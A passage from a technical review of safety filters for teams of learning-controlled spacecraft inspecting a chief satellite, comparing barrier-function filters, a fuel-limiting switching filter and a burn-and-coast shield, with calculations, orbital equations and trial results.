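Pruning works only while the deputies stay apart, and the number of close pairs also grows roughly with the square of the team size. Suppose the deputies are placed at random on a sphere of radius 100 m around the chief. The chance that a given pair is within d metres of each other is d²/(4 × 100²), which is 1.4% for the 23 m cut-off. The average number of close pairs is 0.14 for five deputies, 0.6 for ten and 2.6 for twenty.

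These figures are probably too low for a real team. Deputies have a reason to gather over the sunlit half, which would roughly double the figures. Copies of one policy may also head for the same place, as Stephenson and Schaub found with their pairs.

The pairwise Sun rule gets harder to satisfy much sooner. Its cones cover 13% of all directions, so a team of five at random positions breaks the rule in 1.3 pairs on average, a team of ten in 6 and a team of twenty in 25. A large team could satisfy it only by flying in a suitable formation. For example, all the deputies could stay at the same distance from the chief and within 60 degrees of the Sun's direction as seen from the chief, so that no line between two deputies enters the cones. But the formation would have to follow the Sun around the chief, which would use fuel, and the policies would have to be trained to hold it.

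### When no command satisfies every row

The separation barrier guarantees a solution for two deputies on their own, but not for three, even with a centralized filter. Suppose deputy B is at rest between A and C, well away from the chief. A and C are each 14 m from B, centre to centre, and approaching it at 1 m/s. Under the 2024 rules, the speed limit at a 4 m gap is 1.06 m/s, so every pair satisfies its constraint. But that limit assumes both members of a pair brake, and B cannot accelerate away from A and C at once. With α(h) = 0.1h, A and C would each need about 1.5 N of braking thrust, but each has only 1 N.

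The deputies might still avoid a collision by quickly dodging sideways, but these rows require braking along the line, so the optimization has no solution. The 2023 rules would have excluded this state, because the deputies would collide within seconds if they stopped thrusting. That exclusion helps explain how the centralized filter could succeed in all 2,000 runs of that study. Losing it is another drawback of dropping passive safety between deputies.

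A lower speed limit, set assuming no help from B, would prevent this case but not a pile-up in a queue. If B is braking hard to avoid a deputy ahead while A closes on B from behind, A's full braking only matches B's, so the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate.

In the 2023 study, each deputy's filter sets three thrust components. Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets published in 1923, implies that if such a filter has no solution, some group of at most four constraints cannot all be satisfied together, counting the thrust limits as one constraint. There are 5,985 groups of four for a team of five and 720,720 for a team of twenty. Most of those groups can never conflict in practice. Still, the number of groups grows 120-fold while the number of constraints in each filter roughly triples, so a test that finds no conflict with five deputies is weak evidence that there will be none with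 twenty.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of team size. Lederer and colleagues tested their distributed filter on two, three and four agents that all had to move to the same point on a line without touching. Violations rose with team size, which they attribute partly to random starts being unsafe more often and partly to a jump in difficulty from three agents to four. The result therefore doesn't show how much conflicting constraints contributed. They also needed 100,000 training samples for four agents rather than 20,000, because their filter learns one barrier for the whole team. Dunlap and colleagues can instead reuse the same formula for every new pair.

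Xu and colleagues avoid conflicts by building every constraint around one shared plan. At each step, their filter predicts what would happen if all the vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes, and permits only commands after which that plan would still be safe. The plan therefore satisfies all the constraints at once, however many vehicles there are. In the decentralized version, each vehicle may depart from the plan by a share of the spare distance, and the vehicle approaching the other gets the larger share. The proof assumes an exact model and reliable communication without delay.

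A spacecraft team's shared plan could be to brake relative to the chief, but the filter would have to check in advance that the whole team can brake safely, including any deputies queued behind one another. Deputies cannot stop and wait as cars can, so a safe drift would be a better shared plan. Stephenson and Schaub's shield relies on one.

### Which constraints give way

The 2024 filter handles conflicts with slack variables, which measure how far it lets each constraint fall short. Dunlap and colleagues change the optimization to

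$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u_{des}-u\|^2+\sum_i w_i\delta_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(x,u)+\alpha(h_i(x)) \ge \delta_i$$

A negative δ relaxes the constraint. The weight w is 10¹², so the filter will override the policy completely before it relaxes a constraint by any meaningful amount. Reversing full thrust on all three axes adds only 12 to the objective, as much as a shortfall of 0.0000035 in one constraint.

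All the relaxable constraints have the same weight, so none has priority when two conflict. Because the penalty is also squared, the solution with the lowest penalty usually violates both a little. If two constraints directly oppose each other with equal strength, each takes half of the shortfall. If one had a weight 100 times larger, the other would take about 99% of it.

Equal weights do not make the constraints equally important, because a shortfall is measured as an acceleration for the speed constraint and as a speed for the passive-safety constraint. An operator who would rather overheat a component slightly than blind the camera has to set the weights to reflect that preference. The study does not rank the constraints in this way.

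A brief shortfall may do no harm, because deep inside the safe set it only lets the deputy approach the edge faster than usual. A lasting shortfall pushes the deputy out of the safe set. With α(h) = 0.1h, a constant shortfall of 0.001 m/s² in the speed constraint would let the deputy settle at 0.01 m/s above the limit.

Slack variables let the filter relax every constraint except the two kinds that prevent collisions, with the chief and with other deputies. Each deputy has 12 other constraints regardless of team size, but the number of collision constraints between deputies grows as the team does. Slack therefore helps when pointing, temperature and speed limits conflict, but not when two collision constraints conflict, as they do for deputy B. The study does not describe a fallback for that case.

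A claim that a filter assures "all constraints" therefore means different things in the two studies. The 2023 study used no slack variables, so an unresolved conflict counted as a failure, which revealed the decentralized filter's 90.95% success rate. With slack, a filter can return a command at every step while violating some constraints. The 2024 filter can guarantee only that there are no collisions, and only while a solution exists. It treats the other constraints as very strong preferences, including passive safety against the chief, which matters most if the thrusters fail. A log of how often and by how much each slack variable was used would show whether this matters in practice.

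### The largest teams tested

Dunlap and colleagues tested up to five deputies in both studies, and Stephenson and Schaub tested two. A team of two has only one pair, so a conflict like B's cannot arise. Five deputies have ten pairs, but pairwise rows become the majority in the centralized 2023 filter only at seven deputies. The tests with 40 vehicles and 50 robots are simulations without Sun avoidance or orbital drift.

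A larger test would be easy to run for the 2024 policies, since they accept any number of neighbours. Operators may not need more than five deputies, though. Stephenson and Schaub expect the number to have "a low upper bound" in practice. That seems right for a single small chief, because extra deputies would still have to wait for the Sun to light the far side. A space station could justify a larger team and would also give the deputies more room.

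## Why a fuel limit needs a different kind of filter

Dunlap and colleagues kept the fuel limit out of the 2023 quadratic program because every correction the filter makes burns fuel. A filter that forbids further fuel use cannot brake to avoid a collision.

The limit applies to each deputy's accumulated delta-v, in metres per second:

$$20-\Delta v(t)\ \ge\ 0, \qquad \Delta v(t)=\int_{0}^{t}\frac{|F_x|+|F_y|+|F_z|}{m}\,dt$$

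Full thrust on all three axes adds up to 3 N. For a 12 kg deputy, that uses 0.25 m/s of the fuel allowance every second, so the whole allowance lasts 80 seconds.

### Fuel as a barrier

Let h be the delta-v a deputy has left. With α(h) = 0.1h, the usual barrier condition becomes a ceiling on total thrust, in newtons:

$$|F_x|+|F_y|+|F_z|\ \le\ 1.2\,h$$

This constraint works on its own. A deputy can always satisfy it by switching off its thrusters, and a quadratic program can include it as eight linear inequalities, one for each combination of signs.

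The fuel barrier can conflict with the other constraints in the program. Two deputies 20 m apart and closing at 1.77 m/s must each brake with 0.94 N, which the fuel barrier allows only if each has at least 0.78 m/s of delta-v left. With less, the program has no solution, even though fuel remains. Slack variables would let the program produce a command, but that command would violate one of the two constraints. If the separation constraint allows no slack, as in December 2024, the command violates the fuel constraint whenever the two conflict, so the filter no longer guarantees the fuel limit.

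A deputy can recharge its battery, but no command can refill its propellant tank. In the December 2024 study, each deputy uses 15 W, and its solar panels produce about 45 W when they face the Sun. To raise the charge, a filter can turn the panels towards the Sun with reaction wheels, which use no propellant. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, similarly used a barrier function to keep wheeled robots charged. The robots work freely until their charge runs low and then have to go and recharge.

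### Parking while there is still fuel

The 2023 study therefore enforces the fuel limit with a switching filter, which works like this:

1. At each step, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre that takes the deputy from its present state to an orbit around the chief that needs no thrust.
2. It adds the fuel for that manoeuvre to the fuel already spent. If the total stays within 20 m/s, the requested command can go ahead.
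3. If the total would exceed 20 m/s, the backup controller takes over and flies the manoeuvre.
4. The filter then stays latched to the backup controller.

Without the latch, the fuel test would pass again once the deputy had parked, and the controller that wasted the fuel would regain control. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) reports rapid switching in an unlatched filter that also relied on a predicted backup manoeuvre. That filter took about 3.5 times as long to compute as a quadratic program with ready-made barrier functions.

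The parking orbits are closed ellipses centred on the chief. A deputy is on one if its velocity satisfies

$$\dot x=\frac{n\,y}{2}, \qquad \dot y=-2n\,x$$

Substituting the second condition into the Clohessy-Wiltshire equation for x gives ẍ = −n²x, a simple oscillation with the same period as the orbit. The motion along y has the same period and twice the amplitude, so an ellipse with radial half-width b (its greatest distance above or below the chief) extends 2b ahead and 2b behind. The deputy can also swing in and out of the orbital plane without affecting its motion within the plane.

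The 2023 paper gives these conditions twice, and one version has a stray minus sign in the first condition. The wrong sign still produces a closed orbit, but its centre is twice as far ahead of the chief as the deputy is. A deputy 87 m above and 100 m ahead of the chief would enter an orbit that passes through the chief. The 2021 docking study has the correct sign.

### What parking costs and what it protects

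Parking is usually cheap. Any position in the orbital plane lies on exactly one of these ellipses, so the deputy can park by correcting its velocity where it is. The cost is

$$\left|\dot x-\frac{n\,y}{2}\right|+\left|\dot y+2n\,x\right|$$

For a deputy at rest 100 m above the chief, that comes to 0.21 m/s. Under the 2023 velocity limit of 1 m/s per axis, it is at most about 3.1 m/s for any ellipse that obeys the limit. The policy can therefore use at least 16 or 17 of its 20 m/s before the filter intervenes. The largest such ellipse has a half-width of 487 m, so a deputy more than 487 m above or below the chief would have to move closer first. The study's backup controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that weighs tracking error against thrust, and it may use somewhat more fuel than a direct correction.

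As printed, the fuel test starts its prediction from the current state, before the requested command has acted. One more second of full thrust could use 0.25 m/s and increase the amount needed for parking by 0.17 m/s. The filter should therefore either keep about 0.4 m/s in reserve or start the prediction one step later.

The ellipse must also be large enough. If a deputy parks 15 m directly ahead of the chief, its ellipse has a half-width of 7.5 m, so a quarter of an orbit later the deputy passes 7.5 m above or below the chief's centre, inside the 10 m limit. A 500-second passive-safety check would not catch this, because the deputy takes about 1,000 seconds to cross the limit. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues avoids this by accepting only ellipses whose half-width is at least the minimum safe distance. The 2021 controller also picks from a prepared set of orbits, whereas the formula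 in the 2023 paper uses whichever ellipse passes through the deputy's position.

On a suitable ellipse, the deputy stays clear of the chief and within the speed limits, but Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that the ellipse may not satisfy all the other constraints. Whether the deputy obeys the Sun rule, for example, depends on where it parks. In the orbital plane, it circles the chief once per orbit in the same direction as the Sun, so if it parks well over on the sunlit side, it stays there and can keep photographing lit surface without using fuel. If it parks in the middle of the forbidden cone on the dark side, it remains in or near the cone.

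### The test with one deputy

The researchers tested the switching filter in a single simulation of 7,000 seconds, a little over one orbit. The simulation had one deputy and a controller designed to use as much fuel as possible. The filter switched to the backup controller before the deputy's total delta-v reached 20 m/s. The deputy then settled on an ellipse around the chief, and its total delta-v stopped rising.

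This shows that the mechanism works from one starting state. The paper tests the other constraints from many starting states, in 2,000 runs, but does not do the same here. It also does not explain how the backup controller and the barrier functions interact. If the barrier functions can still correct the backup controller's commands, the deputy may need more fuel than the filter predicted. Otherwise, the deputy may violate another constraint on its way to the parking orbit.

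A newer type of filter might reduce the need for abrupt switching. *SafeSpace* (2026) builds barrier functions from several predicted backup manoeuvres. The spacecraft needs only one of them to work, so the safe set is larger than with a single backup. In a simulation, this let a satellite orbiting an asteroid follow its intended orbit more closely. For a deputy, the backups could be different parking orbits. However, the asteroid example has no fuel limit, and a correction to avoid a collision would still use fuel that the deputy needs for parking.

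### Parking a team

Dunlap and colleagues did not test the fuel limit on a team. The examples below are calculations from their equations and limits, not results from the study.

Suppose two deputies run low on fuel and park directly ahead of the chief, one at 200 m and the other at 212 m. They are 12 m apart, which satisfies the 10 m separation rule. They move in phase around their ellipses, which lie in the same plane and have half-widths of 100 m and 106 m. As they swing round to pass above the chief, the gap between their centres shrinks, and neither deputy has fuel left to correct it. The gap falls below 10 m after about 670 seconds and reaches 6 m after a quarter of an orbit.

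The same thing happens whenever two deputies park in phase on coplanar ellipses whose half-widths differ by less than 10 m. The parking in this example would have satisfied the 500-second passive-safety rule. Since the 10 m limit is much larger than a CubeSat, the deputies could break it without touching, but they would repeat the close pass twice per orbit with no way to move apart.

A filter can check for this with very little computation. The difference between two of these ellipses is another ellipse of the same shape, so the deputies' closest approach in the orbital plane depends only on their positions when they park:

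$$\text{closest approach}=\sqrt{(\Delta x)^2+\frac{(\Delta y)^2}{4}}$$

Two deputies that park one behind the other therefore need 20 m between their centres, and two that park one above the other need 10 m. Motion out of the plane can only add to the distance. If both use the same ellipse with a half-width of 100 m, the second must follow at least 97 seconds behind the first.

Deputies that run copies of one policy could park this close together, because they could easily run low on fuel at about the same time and place. They start with the same amount of fuel, and the pairs in Stephenson and Schaub's study often followed nearly the same path.

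One remedy is to assign parking orbits in advance. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) describes an inspection that uses such orbits from the start. The spacecraft drift away from the target, enter parking orbits and inspect from stable relative orbits, changing orbit only to see new parts of the surface. An optimization plans these moves to keep fuel use low, with safety as a constraint. *meSch* (2024), a scheduling method for teams of rechargeable robots, similarly combines a reserve with coordination. It commits the robots to new trajectories only if both a gap condition and a condition on reserve charge hold.

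The other remedy is to set the limit below what the tank holds. In the 2023 paper, the 20 m/s can be a budget for one mission or for the spacecraft's whole life. If it is a mission budget, a parked deputy could still use a little of the remaining fuel in an emergency. Moving two deputies 4 m further apart over ten minutes takes only about 0.01 or 0.02 m/s.

Parking also lowers the speed limit for neighbouring deputies that still have fuel. A parked deputy won't do its share of the braking, so its neighbours must fly slowly enough to do all of it themselves. Across a 10 m gap, their limit is 1.25 m/s.

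The lower speed limit has to take effect before the deputy runs out of fuel. Suppose a neighbour is closing at 1.5 m/s across a 10 m gap when the deputy runs out. Even if the neighbour brakes fully, it hits the deputy at about 0.8 m/s. The 2023 rules would have prevented this approach by requiring passive safety between deputies, but the December 2024 rules would not. A designer adding a fuel limit to the newer filter could have each deputy broadcast its remaining delta-v, and apply the lower speed limit while that deputy can still help with the braking.

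### A penalty in the reward

The December 2024 filter has no fuel limit, so only the reward discourages fuel use, through a penalty of 0.1 for each metre per second of delta-v. In a team of three, a deputy that inspects a third of the surface earns about 0.32, which the penalty for 3.2 m/s would cancel out. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to stay far below 20 m/s, but it does not prevent a deputy from exceeding that in a situation the policy handles badly.

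A penalty can also help a policy decide when to stop. Quinn and colleagues kept their penalty for elapsed time very low so that deputies would end the inspection once new pictures no longer justified the fuel needed to take them. A hard limit cannot have this effect because it does not penalize the first 15 m/s of fuel use.

How much fuel a penalty saves depends heavily on the training. Pilone and Bucchioni trained two algorithms on the same task with the same reward. Proximal policy optimization first used 8 to 12 m/s per episode, then less than 6 m/s once they let it credit an action with rewards up to a full orbit later. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, used 22 to 33 m/s. Its learned model barely reflected the fuel penalty, since cutting the delta-v by 72% hardly changed the predicted reward. Both algorithms covered 98% of the surface, but a designer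 who relied on the penalty alone would have exceeded a 20 m/s budget with DreamerV3.

Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter method for a single inspector, also with a budget of 20 m/s. Their policy chooses among 100 viewpoints, and the software removes any that the inspector lacks the fuel to reach. This limits planned fuel use, though burn errors can make actual use differ by a few per cent. The method reserves no fuel for parking, and the episode ends when no viewpoint is within reach.

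For the keep-out zone, Carer and Abdin automatically adjusted the penalty during training until the average violation rate fell below a chosen value. The same technique could keep average fuel use below a budget, but single flights could still exceed it. Of these methods, only the switching filter both limits fuel use on each flight and leaves the deputy somewhere it can stay, provided the filter's prediction is right and nothing else forces the deputy to thrust.

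Stephenson and Schaub combine a penalty for fuel use with a fuel cap of 10 m/s per deputy, and the policy can observe how much fuel remains. Reaching the cap counts as a failure and ends the episode for that deputy. This happened in 0.3% of the runs with one deputy, both with and without the shield. The paper's text gives the share of shielded runs that missed the fuel or time limit as 2%, but its chart shows 0.3%. A real deputy that reached the cap would still be in orbit, drifting along the path set by its last burn.

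## Burn and coast: a shield that keeps every deputy on a safe drift

A deputy that stops thrusting drifts along the path its last burn set. Stephenson and Schaub base their safety method on that drift. Their deputies fire a short burn, coast, and burn again. Before each burn, the shield computes where the deputy would drift after that burn if it never fired its thrusters again. If the drift would ever bring it too close to the chief or another deputy, the shield changes the burn as little as possible to prevent this.

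Guffanti and D'Amico trace safe drifts to the Apollo rendezvous flights of the 1960s. Later satellite pairs such as GRACE and TanDEM-X flew relative orbits that kept them apart even if control failed. The 2025 study also uses safe drifts to let learned deputies take turns planning burns, because each deputy can predict the paths of all the others while it plans.

### Choosing a burn and a drift time

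The policy outputs four numbers. Three set the direction and size of a burn of up to 1 m/s, and the fourth sets how long the deputy drifts before the next decision. *RSO Inspection*, a single-inspector example published by AVS Lab, allows drifts of up to 11,400 seconds, about two orbits. The trained policies mostly used short drifts and many small burns, even when Stephenson and Schaub added a penalty for each burn.

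Because drifts vary in length, the deputies decide at different times, and training has to discount later rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. A problem with steps of variable length is called a semi-Markov decision process. With time counted in seconds, the study's discount factor (γ) of 0.9999 makes a point inspected one 100-minute orbit later worth about 55% as much, so training favors faster inspection even without an explicit penalty for time.

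### The smallest safe change

Let Δ**v** be the burn the policy requests and δ**v** the shield's change to it. The shield solves

$$\min_{\delta\mathbf v}\ \|\delta\mathbf v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta\mathbf v+\delta\mathbf v\|\le 1\ \text{m/s}$$

and, for the chief and every other deputy c,

$$\mathbf r_c(t)^{T} K_c\, \mathbf r_c(t) > 1 \quad \text{for } t_0\le t\le t_0+t_{max}$$

Here **r**_c(t) is the deputy's position relative to spacecraft c at time t if both drift after the burn at t₀. The matrix K_c describes an ellipsoid around c, and the expression exceeds 1 when the deputy is outside it. For a sphere of radius R, the condition is that the deputy must be more than R from c. In the trials with one deputy, the keep-out zone was a 10 m sphere around the chief and t_max was four orbits. One more condition, described below, covers the time after t_max.

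Each deputy in a team of N has one set of these conditions for the chief and one for each of the other N − 1 deputies, so the number of conditions per deputy grows in proportion to N.

The drift position depends linearly on the burn, but the permitted region is the outside of an ellipsoid, so this is not a quadratic program like the barrier filter's. One small correction may take the deputy past the chief on the left and another may take it past on the right, and a solver can return the larger of the two. That wastes some fuel but does not affect safety, as long as the result meets all the conditions.

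### Drifts that stay safe for good

A deputy that is clear of the chief for four orbits could still hit it on the tenth. To rule this out, Stephenson and Schaub use the fact that a drifting deputy's average position moves in only one direction, along the chief's direction of travel. The deputy only oscillates up and down and across the orbital plane.

The deputy's average drift depends on δa, the difference between the semi-major axes of the two orbits. If the deputy's orbit is larger, the deputy takes longer to go round the Earth and falls behind by about 3π δa per orbit. If its orbit is smaller, it pulls ahead, and if the two orbits are the same size, it repeats the same loop.

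A drift is therefore safe in the long run if it repeats, or if the deputy has already cleared the other spacecraft and is moving away. Let y_min and y_max be the rear and front limits of the deputy's current loop, and let R_y be half the width of the keep-out zone in the same direction. Two inequalities at time t₀ + t_max cover every case:

$$\delta a\,(y_{min}-R_y)\le 0, \qquad \delta a\,(y_{max}+R_y)\le 0$$

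If δa is positive, the second inequality requires the whole loop to be behind the keep-out zone. If δa is negative, the first requires it to be ahead. If δa is zero, both hold automatically, and the loop repeats, so the four-orbit check has already covered it.

A loop that extends 100 m ahead of the chief and 100 m behind it must drift back 110 m for its front edge to clear a 10 m keep-out sphere. With δa = 10 m, the loop moves back 94 m per orbit and is clear after 1.2 orbits. With δa = 1 m, it moves only 38 m in four orbits, so the shield rejects the drift. This rejection is correct if the motion lies in the orbital plane, because the front edge would reach the keep-out sphere after about ten orbits.

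The condition also rejects some safe drifts. A deputy can spiral slowly past the chief without coming close if it is always well above, below or to the side of the chief when the two are level along the orbit. GRACE and TanDEM-X used this kind of separation. Stephenson and colleagues derived a simpler condition for circular orbits in April 2025, and they acknowledge that it is stricter than necessary for this reason. The later version also covers eccentric orbits.

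### Which moments to check

A computer can test the keep-out condition only at a finite number of times, and a deputy might cut through the zone between two of them. Checking every second for four orbits would take more than 20,000 tests per neighbour. The shield instead limits each gap between checks according to how soon the deputy could reach the zone:

$$t_{i+1}-t_i \ \le\ \min\left(\frac{D_i+\varepsilon}{\max(v_i,\,v_{i+1})},\ 500\ \text{s}\right)$$

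D_i is the distance from the deputy to the edge of the zone at check i, v is the deputy's speed relative to the other spacecraft, and ε is how far the designer lets the deputy cut into the zone undetected. Ignoring ε, a deputy 210 m from the chief and moving at 0.2 m/s would need at least 1,000 seconds to reach a sphere of 10 m radius around the chief, so the 500-second limit applies. At 30 m and the same speed, the time between checks must shrink to 100 seconds.

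The right gaps depend on the path, which depends on the burn the shield has yet to choose. The calculation therefore goes in rounds:

1. Solve the problem with a check every 500 seconds, roughly fifty checks in all.
2. Test whether any gap is too long for the resulting path.
3. If so, add checks where the path needs them and solve again.
4. Stop when every gap is short enough.

The shield keeps the old checks when it adds new ones, because otherwise it could alternate between two solutions that each look safe only under their own set of checks. It also keeps a separate list of checks for each neighbour, so a distant neighbour needs few.

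The formula uses the higher of the speeds at the two ends of a gap, so it can underestimate the movement if the speed peaks in between. The error should be small because the gaps are so short compared with an orbit. The mean solution time with one deputy was 0.079 seconds, and 0.056% of calculations took more than 1.5 seconds. The April version, which used equal gaps throughout, took about 1.0 second on average.

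### Why a safe choice always exists

The earlier sections showed how a barrier filter can run out of permitted commands. The shield avoids this through an argument by induction:

1. At the start, every deputy is on a drift that never enters the keep-out zone around the chief or another deputy.
2. One deputy plans a burn while all the others keep drifting.
3. That deputy can always choose δ**v** = −Δ**v**, which cancels the burn. It then stays on its old drift, which is safe, so the optimization has at least one solution.
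4. Any solution puts the deputy on a drift that is clear of every other spacecraft. The other deputies' drifts have not changed. All of them are therefore on safe drifts again, and the argument applies to the next burn.

Cancelling the burn satisfies the constraints with all the neighbours at once, so a deputy between two others cannot face the impossible combination of constraints that makes the barrier filter fail. If the calculation has not finished when the burn is due, the deputy can also keep drifting and try again later.

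The argument requires a check with no time limit, such as the long-run condition, so that a drift that passes once keeps passing until the next burn. Under a 500-second rule like the one from 2023, a drift can pass now and fail later without any burn.

The trials do not guarantee that every deputy starts on a safe drift. Each run puts the deputies at random positions 250 to 750 m from the chief, moving at up to 1 m/s in a random direction. Some of those drifts could lead to a collision, and the first burn has to correct them. This should rarely be difficult, because the burn can be up to 1 m/s and the chief is at least 250 m away. The shielded runs had no collisions. A real team could check its starting drifts before switching on the learned policies.

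### Two deputies deciding at once

The requirement that only one deputy acts at a time is easier to break. At the start of each run, every deputy needs an action at the same moment. Later decisions can coincide too. In AVS Lab's *Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making*, a tutorial on the lab's training software, a deputy cannot choose a new action while carrying one out, but two deputies that finish together both choose. With the 5-second steps used in the lab's inspection example, if two deputies each burned about every ten minutes at unrelated times, they would burn in the same step at least once in nearly one flight in five.

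Suppose two deputies sit 40 m apart on the chief's orbit, and each policy requests a drift through the point halfway between them. Each new path stays well clear of the neighbour's current position, so both shields approve, and the deputies then meet at the midpoint. Copies of the same policy are especially likely to produce matching requests.

Having the deputies act in a fixed order solves the problem. If deputy 1 goes first and broadcasts its new path, deputy 2 can check its own burn against that path. Deputy 2 can still cancel safely, because deputy 1 has already checked its new path against deputy 2's old one. If the broadcast does not arrive, deputy 2 should skip its burn. Stephenson and Schaub do not describe such a rule, but it would need little extra equipment because they assume that nearby deputies can communicate freely. Their results are evidence that coinciding burns caused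 no collision in the trials, but the proof covers only burns made in turn.

A real burn also takes time. The 12 kg deputy from the earlier examples, with 1 N of thrust, needs 1.2 seconds to change its velocity by 0.1 m/s and 12 seconds for 1 m/s. Other deputies would have to wait until the burn ends.

### Burns that miss

After an inaccurate burn, the deputy is on a drift that the shield has not checked. Small errors matter because the deputy coasts for so long. A velocity error of v in the direction of travel moves the deputy by 3vT over an orbit of period T. In a 102-minute orbit, an error of 1 mm/s moves it 18 m, which is more than the radius of the keep-out sphere.

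In Guffanti and D'Amico's simulations of VISORS, a telescope made of two CubeSats, the size of each burn varies with a standard deviation of 5%, a realistic error for a small spacecraft. For a burn of 0.1 m/s along the direction of travel, that is an error of 5 mm/s, which puts the spacecraft 92 m off after one orbit. AVS Lab's inspection example instead applies each burn exactly and instantly.

The shield runs again at the next decision, using the deputy's actual position and velocity, and will often find a burn that makes the path safe. But step 3 of the argument no longer holds, because cancelling the next burn would leave the deputy on its unsafe drift. The shield is therefore not guaranteed to have a permitted choice.

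A burn that stops halfway can be dangerous even if the old and new drifts are both safe. Suppose the old drift would pass 20 m above the chief and the new one would pass 20 m below it at the same moment. Because the deputy's position depends linearly on the burn, half the burn would make it hit the chief. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) addresses this by checking the entire coast that would follow each fraction of the burn, from none to all.

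Other planners add a margin for errors:

- Guffanti and D'Amico increase the required separation by an amount that covers navigation errors, burn errors and unmodelled forces to three standard deviations. A larger burn gets a larger margin. In a two-orbit VISORS transfer, the safe plan used 0.27 m/s, about 7% more than a plan without the safety requirement.
- *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (2025) covers the same three sources of error by limiting the probability that a drifting spacecraft enters the safety zone.
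- *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), a method for the CAPSTONE 02 spacecraft near the Moon, tests each planned burn in a more accurate model of the motion. If the test finds a violation, the planner assumes a larger burn error and designs the burn again. The spacecraft then stays further away.

The shield could use similar margins without retraining the policy, because its keep-out zone is set separately. Stephenson and Schaub show one flight with a 100 m sphere instead of the 10 m one. The deputy stayed outside the sphere and still finished the inspection, though less efficiently.

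### A simple model in a more complicated orbit

The shield predicts drifts with linear equations for two spacecraft that assume a perfectly round Earth with no air. The simulator used to test it includes drag and the Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes gravity uneven. Both act almost equally on two similar spacecraft a few hundred metres apart, so most of the effect cancels out of their relative motion, but the rest builds up over time.

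A spacecraft cannot count on a 10 m margin over several orbits without corrections. In Guffanti and D'Amico's VISORS simulations, a spacecraft that flew a precomputed five-orbit plan without corrections ended an average of 165 m from its target along the direction of travel. That figure includes burn errors and comes from a different mission, so it is not an estimate of the shield's prediction error.

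In normal operation, the deputy checks its actual state again at each decision, often within minutes. The prediction error over such a short coast is small, so the shield's model does not need to be accurate over several orbits. But a deputy that loses its thrusters would have to follow its predicted drift for days, and even a loop that repeats exactly in the model would slowly shift in reality. The reported trials test safety during operation but not after a failure, because none of them switches a deputy off.

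A margin would help here as well. AVS Lab's inspection example gives each spacecraft a collision radius of 2 m. If the 2025 trials used the same radii, a collision meant coming within 4 m, and the 10 m sphere left about 6 m for errors in the model. In the April study, the shield enforced a separation of 20 m to guarantee 10 m, but movement between checks could use up the entire difference, leaving no separate allowance for drag and uneven gravity.

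### What the trials found

Stephenson and Schaub ran 1,000 trials of each arrangement with the shield and 1,000 without it. Each cell shows the result without the shield, then with it.

| Measure | One deputy | Two copies of the single-deputy policy | Two deputies trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.7% → 99.7% | 84.9% → 99.9% | 96.3% → 93.3% |
| Collision | 1.0% → 0 | 15.0% → 0 | 3.6% → 0 |
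| Out of time | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 6.8% |
| Out of fuel | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0 → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Mean duration, orbits | 2.18 → 2.42 | 1.74 → 1.83 | 2.37 → 2.97 |
| Mean total delta-v, m/s | 2.63 → 2.93 | 4.70 → 5.19 | 3.61 → 4.18 |

(The outcomes in the study's chart for the shielded pair trained together add up to 100.2%.)

The copied policies are the hardest test. They learned alone and receive no information about another deputy, so they have no way to avoid one. Both deputies first head for a position with a good view of the sunlit side, then follow the light around the chief. The policy's actions vary randomly only within a narrow range, so the two deputies often arrive at the same place at the same time. Without the shield, they collided in about one run in seven.

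The shield prevented all of these collisions, using an average of about 0.5 m/s of extra delta-v in total across the two deputies. This is stronger evidence for a safety filter than the December 2024 results, which include no runs with the filter off. By the same rule of thumb as before, no collisions in 1,000 runs puts the true collision rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, for this simulator and these starting conditions.

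In the one-deputy trials, the shield changed 36.2% of burns, by an average of 0.052 m/s. Only 1% of the unshielded runs ended in a collision, so most of these changes cannot have prevented one. The shield was probably replacing burns that would have left the deputy on a dangerous drift if it never burned again, although the policy would have burned again anyway. Stephenson and colleagues gave the same explanation in April for their shield, which changed only 5.6% of burns.

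### Slower, safer and out of time

Without the shield, the deputies trained together collided less often than the others, but adding it hurt their performance the most. Their timeouts rose from none to 6.8% of runs, more than the 3.6% of runs in which the shield prevented a collision. If the mean duration includes runs that reached the ten-orbit limit, these timeouts account for most of its increase from 2.37 to 2.97 orbits.

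The study does not explain the timeouts. The shield cannot be the whole cause, because the copied policies needed it far more and never ran out of time. The trained pair flew differently, with one deputy often inspecting the chief while the other made a wide loop outside the 250 m inspection range. If the shield blocked the burn that would have brought the second deputy back, the policy might have kept requesting similar burns that were also blocked. The researchers appear to have trained the policies without the shield, so the pair would have had no practice working around its corrections. A natural next test would be to train with the shield switched on, as Dunlap and colleagues did with their filter.

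With the shield on, the trained pair took 23% longer than a single deputy, used 43% more delta-v and failed more often. The two copies finished 24% sooner than one deputy but used 77% more delta-v. Part of their gain probably comes from flying slightly different versions of the same path, so one camera captures edge points that the other just misses.

Stephenson and Schaub suggest that a second deputy brings little benefit around a simple sphere because the extra fuel used to avoid collisions outweighs the gain in speed. The shield accounts for only part of that extra fuel. Even without it, the trained pair took longer than one deputy and used 37% more delta-v.

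The Boulder researchers found a clearer advantage in letting a deputy coast. In a 2024 study by van Wijk, Dunlap and others, a single deputy with continuous thrust used 12.86 to 26.00 m/s of delta-v. The Boulder policies used only 10–20% as much, but the April policy took 2.9 orbits, while the single deputy finished in about 0.6. Continuous thrust doesn't always need so much delta-v. In the December 2024 example, three deputies took a similar time and used less than 6 m/s between them, though under easier lighting rules.

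### What each filter expects of a neighbour

The shield and the decentralized barrier filter both run on one deputy and let the other deputies choose their own commands, but their safety arguments depend on different assumptions about how those deputies behave.

| Situation | Barrier filter on each deputy | Shield |
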